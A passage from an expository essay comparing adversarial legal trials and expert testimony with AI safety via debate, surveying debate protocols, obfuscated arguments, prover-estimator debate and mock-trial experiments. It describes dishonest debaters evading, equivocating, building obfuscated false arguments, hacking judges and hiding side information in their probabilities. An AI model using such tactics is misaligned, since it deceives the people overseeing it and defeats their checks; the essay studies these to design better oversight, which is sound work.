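He thought it used specialised knowledge poorly and expensively, and he was most interested in reforms that would require court-appointed experts. Langbein's case is strongest when limited to experts, since someone can doubt that judges should run whole lawsuits and still think that the parties should not choose the experts.

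### What a novice can go on

The philosopher Scott Brewer examined Hand's question more closely in *Scientific Expert Testimony and Intellectual Due Process* (1998), which considers four ways a judge or juror might choose between scientists. They could assess the science themselves, but they lack the training. They could apply general standards of reasoning, such as whether an expert contradicts himself, but two competent experts will usually both pass. They could watch the experts' manner, but a confident manner is easy to fake or practise. Or they could compare credentials, but both experts normally have good ones, and it may take another expert to say whose are more relevant.

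Brewer concluded that jurors often have no good reason for believing one scientist over the other, even when they happen to pick the right one. He considered this unfair to the losing party, who is entitled to a decision that is not arbitrary. His preferred solution was that whoever has the legal authority to decide should also be scientifically competent.

Alvin Goldman was a little more hopeful. In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) he listed five kinds of evidence a novice might use: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with each, what other experts think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

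Track records can be useful because some expert claims can be checked later. A novice cannot verify an astronomer's calculations but can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. An astronomer who consistently predicts eclipses correctly has earned some trust on matters the novice can never check.

Counting experts is less straightforward. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru says, the thousandth follower adds no evidence beyond the first. Agreement among more people is stronger evidence only to the extent that they have judged the matter at least partly for themselves. A partisan trial also tends to hide how many experts hold each view. If Timmerbeil's imaginary patient Paul sued in America, the jury would hear one expert for the majority's method and one for the minority's, and might think that specialists were evenly divided.

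A contest supplies the experts' arguments more freely than anything else. Goldman thought that a novice who cannot follow an argument might still notice how the exchange goes. If one expert answers every objection and the other is repeatedly stuck, that is some evidence that the first knows more. But it is weak evidence, because quick and smooth replies can come from practice or temperament. It is weaker still in a trial, because lawyers choose experts partly for how they perform and then prepare them to testify. An honest expert may also hesitate because the honest answer is complicated.

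A debate judge has even less evidence about which side to trust. If the two debaters are copies of the same AI system, they have the same credentials, track record and interest in winning. They differ in little except their arguments, so the judge must rely heavily on the kind of evidence that Brewer and Goldman found hardest for a novice to use. Experiments with mock jurors and debate judges test how much difficulty people have with such evidence.

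### What spending can buy

The economist Gordon Tullock preferred Continental procedure for another reason. In an adversarial trial, he argued, much of the money pays for efforts to mislead the court. A simple model associated with him shows how that spending can affect the result. Let *x* be what the truthful side spends on its case and *y* what the other side spends. The truthful side then wins with probability

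*ax* / (*ax* + *y*)

where *a* is the advantage that truth confers. With *a* = 3, each pound spent on the true case does as much as three pounds spent on the false one. If both sides spend the same, the truthful side wins 75% of the time. If the false side spends three times as much, that falls to 50%, and the trial is no better than tossing a coin.

The model also predicts how much each side will spend. Each keeps spending until another pound would raise its expected winnings by less than a pound. If both have £160,000 at stake and *a* is 3, each spends £30,000, so half of the total £60,000 goes on supporting the false case. If the false side has three times as much at stake as its opponent, it spends three times as much, and the truthful side's chance of winning drops to 50%. A drug company defending a false case against a single patient might be in this position if it expects thousands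 of similar lawsuits.

Nearly all of these results depend on *a*, and the model does not supply its value. Milgrom and Roberts in effect assume that it is enormous, since in their model nobody can lie and the decision maker understands every document. Hand's argument implies that on technical questions it may be close to 1, in which case the true side has about an even chance of winning when both sides spend equally. The value presumably varies by question and is higher where a judge can check a claim directly. A 75% success rate for the contest would not by itself favor a neutral inquiry, because we would also need to know how often the inquiry would be right.

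### One in 73 million

Sally Clark, an English solicitor, lost two baby sons, one in 1996 and the other in 1998. Prosecutors accused her of killing both. At her 1999 trial, *R v Clark*, they called Sir Roy Meadow, an eminent paediatrician, who told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million.

The number came from a large study of infant deaths, which estimated the chance of a cot death at 1 in 8,543 for a household with no smokers, at least one wage earner and a mother over 26. Meadow multiplied 8,543 by itself to get 72,982,849. He compared the odds to winning a bet on an 80-to-1 horse in the Grand National four years in a row.

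Multiplying the chances works only if the events are independent, like two throws of a die. Brothers share genes and a home, so whatever contributed to one unexplained death may also contribute to a second. If one cot death made another ten times as likely, for example, the figure would be 1 in 7.3 million.

Even if the figure had been correct, a juror could easily have mistaken it for the chance that Clark was innocent. But two babies had already died, so the jury had to compare the possible explanations. Mothers who murder two of their babies are also extremely rare. If such murders also happened in 1 family in 73 million, and there were no other explanations, the two deaths alone would make Clark as likely to be innocent as guilty.

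A defence expert challenged the figure at the trial, telling the jury that simply squaring the number was wrong, and the judge warned that courts do not convict people on statistics. Neither side called a statistician. The jury convicted Clark by ten votes to two. At her first appeal, in 2000, her lawyers submitted reports from statisticians that explained the errors. The Court of Appeal accepted that the criticism had some merit, but decided that the figure had mattered very little compared with the medical evidence, and upheld the convictions.

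The contest thus produced the right objection twice without undoing the damage. This is probably partly because Meadow could make his claim in one sentence and a comparison to horse racing, while the reply had to explain statistical independence. Goldman's signs would not have helped the jurors much, since Meadow had outstanding credentials and a long record. His credentials were in paediatrics and his mistake was in statistics, but a layperson might not notice that he had changed subject. By the time statisticians became involved, the question had become whether the convictions were safe, and a bad number no longer mattered if the appeal judges thought the other evidence was strong enough.

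Clark was released because of evidence that the defence had not had. A pathologist who testified for the prosecution had not disclosed laboratory results showing bacteria in samples from Harry's body. The Court of Appeal quashed the convictions in January 2003, after the results came to light. It added that the statistical evidence would probably have been enough on its own to quash them, and that the comparison with the Grand National might have had a major effect on the jury.

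The case is good evidence that a false claim can survive a competent rebuttal, but weaker evidence that a neutral inquiry does better, because a court looking for an independent authority on cot deaths might well have appointed Meadow. Courts that direct their own inquiries have made similar mistakes. In 2003 a Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of several murders after hearing that the chance of her being on duty by coincidence at so many suspicious incidents was 1 in 342 million. Statisticians outside the court attacked the calculation, doctors re-examined the deaths, and another Dutch court acquitted her in 2010.

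## The view that AI debate can be built to avoid the faults of trials

The designers of an AI debate can copy a debater and question the copy without telling it what has happened in the debate since. They can also rerun debates under different rules, and change the rules whenever debates go wrong. Courts have to work with human witnesses, so nobody could make Sir Roy Meadow forget which side had called him, or rerun Sally Clark's trial under different rules to see which misled the fewest jurors. Debate researchers therefore regard the courtroom as an imperfect guide, and have tried to write rules under which the honest debater wins.

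### Debaters who choose what to defend

Merck's lawyers had to argue that Vioxx had not killed Robert Ernst, whatever they privately thought. AI debaters choose what to defend, and under the rules that Irving and colleagues propose, a debater may say that the question is too hard. It should win if it can defend that position against an opponent that claims to know more.

Irving and colleagues also say that nobody in the game earns a reward for fooling the debate judge. This is true only in the narrow sense that nobody tells a debater to defend a particular falsehood. A debater still earns a reward for a falsehood if judges find it more convincing than the truth. Being free to choose what to defend can even make this worse. A lawyer with a weak case may have to argue a story that the jury doesn't believe, while a debater can look for the falsehood that judges find most convincing, and its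 opponent may settle on the same one.

"AI Safety via Debate" concedes that training a superhuman AI to be convincing "sounds dangerous". It considers rewarding both debaters for honesty, but the designers have no independent test of honesty, so two debaters could tell the same lie and both collect the reward. The paper therefore keeps the game zero-sum.

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) examined how far that reward favours the truth. In their model, much as in Milgrom and Roberts's model of litigation, the debaters know everything and never misstate a fact, and the judge draws the right conclusion from each fact. Unlike in the litigation model, the judge has time for only a limited number of facts. The debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The true answer wins if one debater has enough turns to reveal every relevant fact,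 but it may not win if there are too many facts for that.

Suppose the debaters are asked for the probability that an odd number of ten switches are on. Each switch is as likely to be on as off, and the judge has time to check only eight. After checking them, the judge still puts the probability at 50%, because the other two could be on or off. Both debaters can see all ten switches and know the answer, but a debater who says "50%" will beat one who says "certainly odd", so both will say "50%". The debaters have learned to predict the judge's final belief, even though neither has lied about a switch and the judge has made no mistake.

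Trials and AI debates also treat bad arguments differently. Under Irving and colleagues' rules, a debater can win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, even if the opponent has made several other arguments. (In competitive debating, speakers lose marks for leaving points unanswered.) The rule keeps debates short, because the debaters can go straight to the point they disagree on most. It also makes it risky to pad a case with weak arguments.

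Under this rule, the prosecution would have lost its case against Sally Clark when the defence expert showed that squaring the number was wrong. That looks like an improvement, but the rule would also defeat someone who reaches a true conclusion through one piece of bad work, as Lifecodes may have done with the blood on Castro's watch. Such a result would hardly be acceptable in a criminal court, but it is acceptable in training because the loser forfeits only some reward and learns to leave out the bad argument next time.

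Human judges may find the rule hard to follow. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one misleading one may still believe the moving one. Some good cases also consist of many weak pieces of evidence, any of which an opponent could attack. For these, Irving and colleagues suggest making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that a weak point counts as a flaw only if the debater overstated it.

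### Why lying might be harder than refuting a lie

The main theoretical support for AI debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts computational problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a simple, fast program and give the debaters unlimited computing power. They ask what the program can settle as the debate gets longer.

Alone, the program can answer only questions it can work out quickly. With one adviser, it can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudokus. If an opponent may reply to the adviser, the program can determine whether some proposal survives every possible objection, because a perfect opponent will find a fatal objection if there is one. Each further turn allows a reply to the one before. If the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the program can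 solve any problem in the class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is finding the perfect move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a strong liar. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose a liar says there are seven. The liar must then say how many are in each half of the range. If the two numbers don't add up to seven, the judge will notice. If they do, at least one is wrong, and the honest debater says which. The liar then has to split that half the same way. One possible debate runs as follows.

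| Range in dispute | Liar's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 7 | 6 |
| 9 to 16 | 3 | 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 1 | 0 |
| 15 | 1 | 0 |

After four halvings, the liar has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can check that 15 is 3 × 5. The judge has done some addition and tested one number. Thirty halvings would be enough for a range of about a billion numbers. In Tullock's model of litigation, truth would have an enormous advantage on this question.

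The theorem gives only limited reassurance about human judges. For each problem in PSPACE, there is a judging program that makes perfect debaters give the right answer, but nobody can choose human judges to fit the question in that way. The honest debater must also know which half contains the lie at every step, which is easy for numbers up to 16 but takes an immense amount of computation for very large ranges. Irving and colleagues don't expect real AI systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

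### A debate about handwritten digits

Irving and colleagues tried a small version of debate on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two programs saw the whole image, while the judge, a neural network, saw nothing at first. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing single pixels to the judge. Neither could misreport a pixel, but the program arguing for the false digit could choose pixels that made a 4 look like a 9.

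The judge named the right digit 59.4% of the time when it saw six pixels chosen at random. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the corresponding rates were 48.2% and 85.2%.

These results depended heavily on a rule that the liar must name its false digit before the first pixel. Without the rule, the liar won if the judge settled on any wrong digit, so it could change its story during the game. The honest debater then won only 74.4% of the time with six pixels and 59.7% with four. With four pixels, the rule therefore accounts for 25.5 points of the 37-point improvement. The researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and gave the liar the win if any of them succeeded, so the improvement did not come from making the liar guess which lie would work.

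Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this is probably because another rule restricted the evidence to pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not point to a blank space where an 8 would have a stroke.

The experiment shows that an opponent can often defeat a misleading selection of true facts. It doesn't show what debaters would do if they chose their own answers, because the researchers assigned the sides. It also compares debate with random pixels rather than with a lone adviser (consultancy), so we can't tell how much the opponent added.

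### Debates about floating ice

Irving and colleagues also played an informal game in which people argued about whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and found it extremely difficult to lie. Liars did much better in the physics debates described in *Writeup*, which Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran between people at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short but tricky problems. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one.

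The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes, but the early debates did not work reliably even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions or pretended not to understand them, then asked their own questions to steer the debate away from their weak points. The judges struggled to keep track of which objections a debater had answered.

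The team responded by giving the debates a stricter structure. Each debater made a few short claims, the other raised objections, and the next round dealt with one disputed objection. The judge then decided the whole debate on the small point reached in the last round, as in the prime-counting game. The judge could also assume that one of the debaters was perfectly honest, an assumption jurors can't make about two expert witnesses.

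This made evasion harder but exposed a problem with ambiguous language. One dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but that doesn't make the water spill. The water would spill if "the iceberg" meant the ice and trapped air together and that displaced more, but it doesn't. The debater switched between the two meanings depending on which part of the argument was under attack. Explaining the trick within a 250-character limit was difficult and often didn't work.

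Barnes and colleagues' remedy was a new kind of cross-examination. Whenever a debater makes a claim, the system saves a copy of that debater. The opponent can later ask the copy what it meant by "the iceberg". The copy doesn't know which part of the argument is under attack, so it can't tailor its answer. If it says "only the ice", the honest debater can attack the step from displacement to spilling. If it says "the ice and the air", the honest debater can attack the claim that displacement increases. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

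Courts do something similar when they keep witnesses out of the room until they testify. But a court cannot go back and question a witness as they were before they knew which answer would help. This is easy with an AI system, because one can run the same model again without the later part of the debate. The human debaters had to imitate this by agreeing to go back and replay a debate if somebody's answer had changed.

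Cross-examination also extends the theoretical result from PSPACE to a class called NEXP, again for debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and colleagues thought it seemed to help in practice. They based this on impressions from their own debates, though the iceberg example makes it plausible.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

One problem remained after these changes. Barnes and Christiano named it the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is a false argument so large that even an expert opponent cannot find the flaw that must be in it.

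Their simplest illustration uses a huge number that is the product of two primes. A quick test can show that such a number is not prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. A liar claims that the number is prime and offers two subclaims, that it has no factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one subclaim is false but can't tell which, so the trick that caught the liar in the prime-counting game doesn't work here. If the honest debater guesses, the liar splits that range again.

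Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat a debate, because the honest debater could probably explain why the liar's argument is hard to check. They were more worried about the physics questions, where they found they could always build something similar. A dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant, would probably be true if the wrong answer were right, and otherwise has about an even chance of being true. The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and supports the wrong answer, and repeats the process for the subclaim. After enough repetitions, the argument almost certainly contains a false step, but neither debater knows where it is.

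Suppose such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is false. A judge who checks one step at random has a 0.1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 900 steps to have a 90% chance. The honest debater can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that has no mistakes.

The judge can't solve this by rejecting every long argument, because the true answer may need one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out less than half of the steps in an honest physics argument and already had about 30. For the honest side to win on a step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of it, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

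Better jurors might have helped Sally Clark, because an expert had found the mistake in the case against her, but they would not help with an obfuscated argument, where even an expert can't find the mistake. Obfuscated arguments also weaken the case for treating PSPACE as a guide to what debate can do. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters have limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with the resources they have.

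### Writing out the whole argument

The protocol in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by making the first debater write out every step of its argument in a form that a person could check. The second debater points to one step that it says is wrong, and the debate judge checks only that step. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves effort for both the judge and the honest debater. The judge answers only a fixed number of questions, however long the argument is. The honest debater does little more work than solving the task requires, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

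*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* illustrates the purpose of debate with Robert Moses, the unelected New York official who drafted laws that gave him great power. According to Robert Caro's biography, the legislators who passed them didn't notice what a few key phrases did. Checking every line of an AI-drafted law for such phrases would take a great deal of work. If an equally skilled opponent of Moses had pointed to the worst phrase, a legislator would have needed to examine only that phrase.

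The protocol can also handle questions on which people disagree. Suppose the first debater, an AI system, is reviewing studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. The debater must predict what proportion of human raters would agree that the study is clearly flawed, say 75%. If the second debater objects, the raters look at the study, and the first debater wins if the proportion who agree is close enough to 75%.

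The guarantee holds only if the debaters predict human judgements accurately and small errors in those predictions do not greatly change the final answer. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors allow for raters whose judgements vary at random, but leave open what happens if people are consistently wrong about some questions. A debater could then win by exploiting those errors, a tactic researchers call judge hacking.

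The most restrictive condition is that somebody must be able to write out the whole argument. An AI system may know something through a shortcut that it learned from a vast amount of data, and the version that people could check might be far too long to produce. Letting the debaters state their shortcuts as single steps and expand only the disputed ones would shorten the argument, but the first debater could then include steps that neither side knows how to check, which would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

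Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that even when the verdict is correct, a debater can still choose which true claims to present, in what order, and how to frame them. Lawyers routinely make the same choices. In a mathematical analysis of doubly-efficient debate, the paper shows that a debater can change its probabilities slightly without reducing its chance of winning, and can use those changes to pass the judge information about an unrelated matter. It does not show that this would change what a human judge believes.

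### Putting probabilities on the steps

Prover-estimator debate, which first appeared in 2025, tries to bring back the shorter arguments without letting the liar hide. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the two debaters different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims.
2. The estimator says how likely each subclaim is to be true.
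3. The prover picks a subclaim and bets that the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that the debate judge can check.

The prover gains when it correctly predicts the direction of the estimator's errors and loses when it predicts wrongly. In earlier rounds, the estimator's probabilities are checked against its own later ones, so the estimator is also penalized for inconsistency.

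Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each one a 90% chance of being true and still say that the main claim is false, because one of the ten must be false. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and bets that 90% is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator therefore doesn't need to find the false subclaim to keep the prover from profiting, as long as the prover can't find it either.

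This works for an honest prover only if it knows the right answers to the subclaims in its argument and the argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims can't have a large effect on the conclusion. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a few bad studies won't change the majority. An honest prover that meets both conditions can secure a minimum payoff whatever the estimator does.

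Carol Ernst's case resembled a chain more than a pile of studies. Vioxx had to have caused a clot, the clot a heart attack, and the heart attack the fatal irregular heartbeat. A court can examine three links one at a time, but an error becomes likely in a much longer chain. If an argument has 300 links and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that they all are is only about 5%. An honest prover whose only argument is a long chain may therefore lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one, and they would rather reject a true answer than reward a false one.

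The guarantee against dishonest provers holds without stability, but only on average across many questions. It also depends on an estimator that may need considerably more computing power than the prover. The bound on the extra work grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim in a round, reaching a factor of about a billion for ten subclaims. The researchers call the two sides' effort comparable because they assume that each round has a small, fixed number of subclaims. An early version of the main theorem had an error in the definition of stability, which later co-authors found and fixed.

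*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The second debater either picks a subclaim to dispute or shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case the first debater loses. Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it. If the claim is false but the first debater says that 66 papers support it, at least 17 of those papers don't. Checking one at random has about a 26% chance of exposing the lie, and ten such checks would expose it about 95% of the time. If the first debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error may be enough to make the conclusion wrong. Ten checks would then find that error only about 18% of the time, so the second debater should object that the argument is too sensitive.

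Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one applies to each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if its only information about human judgement comes from asking for verdicts. Long, fragile arguments will therefore remain a problem unless researchers can use other knowledge of how people judge. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead removes the opponent. It gives methods for a weak judge to check a single AI system, for example when a small proportion of wrong human answers would not change the result.

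### An attempt to train the debaters

These theorems describe what good debaters would do, but training still has to produce such debaters. This gap is serious for prover-estimator debate. The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists by describing a procedure for building one, but nobody could run that procedure because every step requires the true answers.

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train both debaters in *When Debate Fails*, a paper for an AAAI symposium. They used small Llama language models and questions about passages of several thousand words. Larger commercial models stood in for the human judge and checked the final subclaims. They trained the estimator to give accurate probabilities and rewarded the prover for exposing the estimator's errors and reaching correct answers.

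Neither debater learned its task. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, with no clear improvement. The prover's behaviour barely changed during training, and its average reward was mostly negative. Its subclaims often had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, so the arguments were hardly stable. The judge's verdicts were noisy, which made it harder for either debater to learn from them. Models with three and eight billion parameters had similar trouble to the original one-billion-parameter model.

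Guan and Hou conclude that a game can reward honesty in theory even if training can't find the honest strategy. They describe the failure as structural rather than a result of using small models, but their experiment is too limited to support that. The models were tiny by 2026 standards, and the debates were too shallow to include the long arguments that prover-estimator debate is meant to handle. The estimator also learned from the judge's labels instead of the original game's payoffs. Guan and Hou themselves say the results don't refute the framework. They never tested whether it stops obfuscated arguments, because their debaters hadn't learned to argue well enough to make any.

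## Does a contest bring out more of the facts than a neutral investigation?

Defenders of adversarial trials expect two rivals to find facts that a neutral investigator would miss, while critics expect the rivals to hide whatever hurts their case. Real trials can't show who is right, because nobody has a complete list of the facts that should have come out. Researchers have therefore staged mock trials, mostly with students, using facts the researchers wrote themselves. The few such experiments suggest that a contest changes which facts come out more than it changes how many, and that it works best when one side has some idea of what the other is hiding.

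### One speaker or two

Fuller thought that hearing two advocates would stop a judge from settling on a theory too soon. Thibaut, Walker and Lind tested a version of this idea in an experiment reported in *Adversary Presentation and Bias in Legal Decision Making* (1972), which Damaska describes and criticises. College students decided whether a man's use of force in a tavern brawl was lawful self-defence after hearing fifty short statements of fact, half suggesting that it was and half that it was not. Before the hearing, the researchers biased some of the students toward conviction by reading them a series of cases in which similar conduct was mostly unlawful.

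In the inquisitorial version, one person read out all 50 statements. In the adversarial version, two people sat at tables labelled "prosecution" and "defense", and each read the 25 statements that helped their side.

The number of speakers made no significant difference to the unbiased students. The biased students convicted more often after hearing one speaker than after hearing two. The gap was widest partway through, when they had heard only the incriminating statements. Diamond and Zeisel, in a 1977 review of Thibaut and Walker's book *Procedural Justice*, suggest that listeners expect a prosecutor to be one-sided and discount what they hear, but may be less critical of someone who seems balanced.

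Damaska accepted the result but doubted that it had much to do with finding facts. The students took every statement as true, so the exercise resembled closing speeches more than the hearing of evidence, and Continental courts also hear closing speeches from both sides. The case also had no right answer to check the verdicts against, so the biased students who convicted may have been correct and those who resisted their bias wrong. Above all, the students who played the judges only listened in both versions, whereas a Continental judge questions the witnesses, so the experiment can't show whether that questioning helps.

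These are good objections to using the experiment to compare courts. They matter less for AI debate, where the judge also mostly listens, and where the obvious alternative to two debaters is one AI system that sets out both sides. If the result carries over, a debate judge is more likely to drop an initial hunch, right or wrong, after hearing the other side from a separate speaker.

Damaska also proposed a better experiment. Researchers would film a staged crime, such as a killing by a drunken driver, and list everything a viewer could observe. Witnesses would watch the film. In some trials a judge would question them, and in others two lawyers would examine and cross-examine them. The researchers would then compare each judge's findings with the film. Most AI debate experiments allow a similar comparison, because they use questions whose answers the researchers already know.

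### Lawyers with weak cases

Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973), in *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, studied the lawyers instead of the judge. They asked 104 first-year law students to prepare another case about a tavern fight. Zemp knocked his friend Adams to the floor and threw something at him, and Adams stabbed Zemp in the stomach with a piece of glass. The students had five chances to buy facts about the fight with points that they believed would affect their pay. Each extra fact cost more than the last, much as a real lawyer's later discoveries take more work than the early ones. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

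The researchers told half of the students to advance one man's interests and said that their pay depended partly on winning. They told the other half to help the judge reach "as fair and accurate a decision as possible". They also arranged for 25%, 50% or 75% of the facts a student bought to favour that student's side.

Partisan students searched harder than neutral ones only when their case looked weak. With 25% of the facts in their favour, they bought 24.5 facts on average if they thought their opponent was neutral and 27.5 if they thought the opponent was partisan. Neutral students in the same position bought 19.0 and 21.5 respectively. When the facts were balanced or favourable, the two groups did not differ significantly in how many facts they bought.

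Neutral students passed on nearly the same mix of facts they had found, while partisans passed on almost nothing that hurt their side. The researchers then paired students to see what a judge would have received from each pair.

| Pair | Mix of facts found | Mix the judge saw |
|---|---|---|
| Two neutral lawyers | 25–75 | about 25–75 |
| Two partisans | 50–50 | about 50–50 |
| Two partisans | 25–75 | about 36–64 |
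| One partisan, one neutral | 25–75 | about 33–67 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 50–50 | 60–40 |
| One partisan, one neutral | 75–25 | 88–12 |

In the last three rows, the first number in each mix is the share that favours the partisan. A partisan facing a neutral lawyer always gained. When two partisans faced each other, the side with the weaker case gained.

The number of facts each student bought explains much of the shift from 25–75 to 36–64. The weaker partisan bought 27.5 facts, of which a quarter, or about 7, were helpful. The stronger partisan bought 17.0, of which three quarters, or about 13, were helpful. If each shows only the helpful ones, 35% of what the judge sees favours the weaker side. If the stronger partisan had bought 22 facts, the share would have been only 29%. On this arithmetic, more than half of the shift comes from the stronger side buying fewer facts, although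 strong partisans did not buy significantly fewer than neutral students.

With the facts split 25–75, two partisans gave the judge 18.1 different facts on average and two neutral lawyers gave 19.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This counts against the claim that a contest brings out the most evidence. It counts less against Milgrom and Roberts's argument, which is about whether the decisive facts come out, regardless of the total number. The study counted facts but did not measure how a judge would have decided.

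### Thoroughness or distortion

Suppose the facts about the fight are evenly balanced overall, but the first ones found run three to one against Adams. Two neutral lawyers would report what they found, and the judge would see a 25–75 split. Two partisans would show the judge a 36–64 split, which is closer to the truth, because Adams's lawyer would have kept looking. Lind and colleagues saw this as a strength of adversarial procedure, since it makes up for bad luck in the early evidence that a neutral investigation would pass on unchanged.

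Now suppose the full set of facts really is three to one against Adams. The neutral lawyers' report is then exactly right, and the partisans' 36–64 makes his case look better than it is. Lind and colleagues acknowledge this drawback. A judge who sees 36–64 cannot tell which of the two situations produced it without knowing how hard each lawyer searched.

In the experiment, the shift was a distortion. The researchers kept the proportion of favourable facts fixed however many a student bought, so extra searching could not correct a misleading first impression. In real cases it sometimes can, as it did with the blood on Castro's watch. The first report was a confident match, and the judge learned how weak that match was only because Castro's lawyers had a reason to keep looking.

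Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, compare adversarial and inquisitorial courts and find that neither is always better. In their model, the parties have better information than the court, but each shows only the evidence that helps it most. An adversarial court takes the midpoint of these two extremes, and an inquisitorial court averages a sample. Suppose a court has to estimate the cost of a repair and four garages quote £900, £1,000, £1,100 and £3,000. The midpoint of the extremes is £1,950 and the average is £1,500, so the £3,000 quote distorts the adversarial estimate more. If the fourth garage had also quoted £1,000, both methods would have given £1,000, and an inquisitorial court that could ask only one or two garages might have done worse than an adversarial one.

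Diamond and Zeisel objected that each student in the 1973 experiment had only one case, while a real lawyer has many. A busy public defender who finds bad facts early might seek a plea bargain instead of searching harder, and spend the time on a case that looks winnable. This objection seriously weakens the experiment's conclusions about lawyers. But an AI debater has no other clients competing for its time, so it may behave more like the students than like a public defender.

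The students also could not answer each other. They worked in separate cubicles without knowing what the other had found, and in some conditions there was no real opponent. AI debate relies on debaters exposing the flaws in what each other has said, which these students could not do.

Even so, partisans passed on slightly more unfavourable facts when they believed that the other lawyer was also a partisan. Lind and colleagues suspected that these students were so keen to win that they mistook some bad facts for good ones. Diamond and Zeisel thought that they might have been disclosing bad facts before their opponent could, as defence lawyers do when they ask their own client about a criminal record. If Diamond and Zeisel are right, a contest can produce some candour before the opponent has said anything.

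### A clue about what the other side is hiding

Block, Parker, Vyborna and Dusek (2000) came closer to testing whether a contest brings out hidden facts. Guerra, Maraki and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems*. One player refereed between "Mr. Right", who deserved to win, and "Mr. Wrong", who knew something that discredited his own case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the evidence and the referee stayed silent until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee controlled the inquiry and the parties were only witnesses.

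When only Mr. Wrong knew the damaging information, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and produced more accurate decisions. The adversarial version did better on both measures when Mr. Right had a clue about the information, so that what the two parties knew was correlated.

An example shows how a clue could reverse the result. A buyer sues the seller of a horse that has gone lame. A vet had warned the seller about the leg before the sale. The damaging fact could lie in any of five areas, such as the horse's training or medical history, and the hearing has time for questions about only four. The seller will answer a direct question truthfully but volunteer nothing.

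In an adversarial hearing, each party chooses two areas. The seller picks two harmless ones. A buyer who doesn't know what the seller is hiding has to guess, and finds the hidden fact 40% of the time. A referee who controls all four choices finds it 80% of the time.

Now suppose the buyer once saw a vet's van outside the stable. The buyer asks about the medical history first and finds the fact every time. The referee doesn't know about the van and still finds the fact only 80% of the time. The contest does better because the person with the clue also has the motive and the power to use it.

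The referee is at a disadvantage only because nobody mentions the van. In a real German court the buyer could mention it, and the judge could then ask the right question. Diamond and Zeisel made a related complaint about Thibaut and Walker's studies, calling the extreme procedures in them "only parodies of the real world". At the inquisitorial extreme, the judge got information only by questioning the parties and decided alone when there was enough. In actual Continental courts the lawyers also suggest evidence and ask questions, so a contest probably has a smaller advantage over those courts than over a referee who never hears about the van.

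The distinction fits two of the trials described earlier. Lifecodes' lack of published research gave Castro's lawyers a clue. Sally Clark's lawyers had nothing to suggest that the prosecution's pathologist was holding back laboratory results, so they did not know to ask for them.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) used the experiment's data to examine cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden, which happened under both procedures. Shin had predicted that adversarial decisions would be more accurate when one party was better informed, because a good arbitrator would hold that party's silence against it. According to Guerra and colleagues, inquisitorial decisions were in fact more accurate. The data did support another prediction, drawn from Dewatripont and Tirole, that adversarial referees would more often split the disputed money equally. This may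 help explain why Shin's prediction failed, since a referee who splits the money because neither side has proved anything is not holding the better-informed party's silence against it.

### Fairness, cost and care

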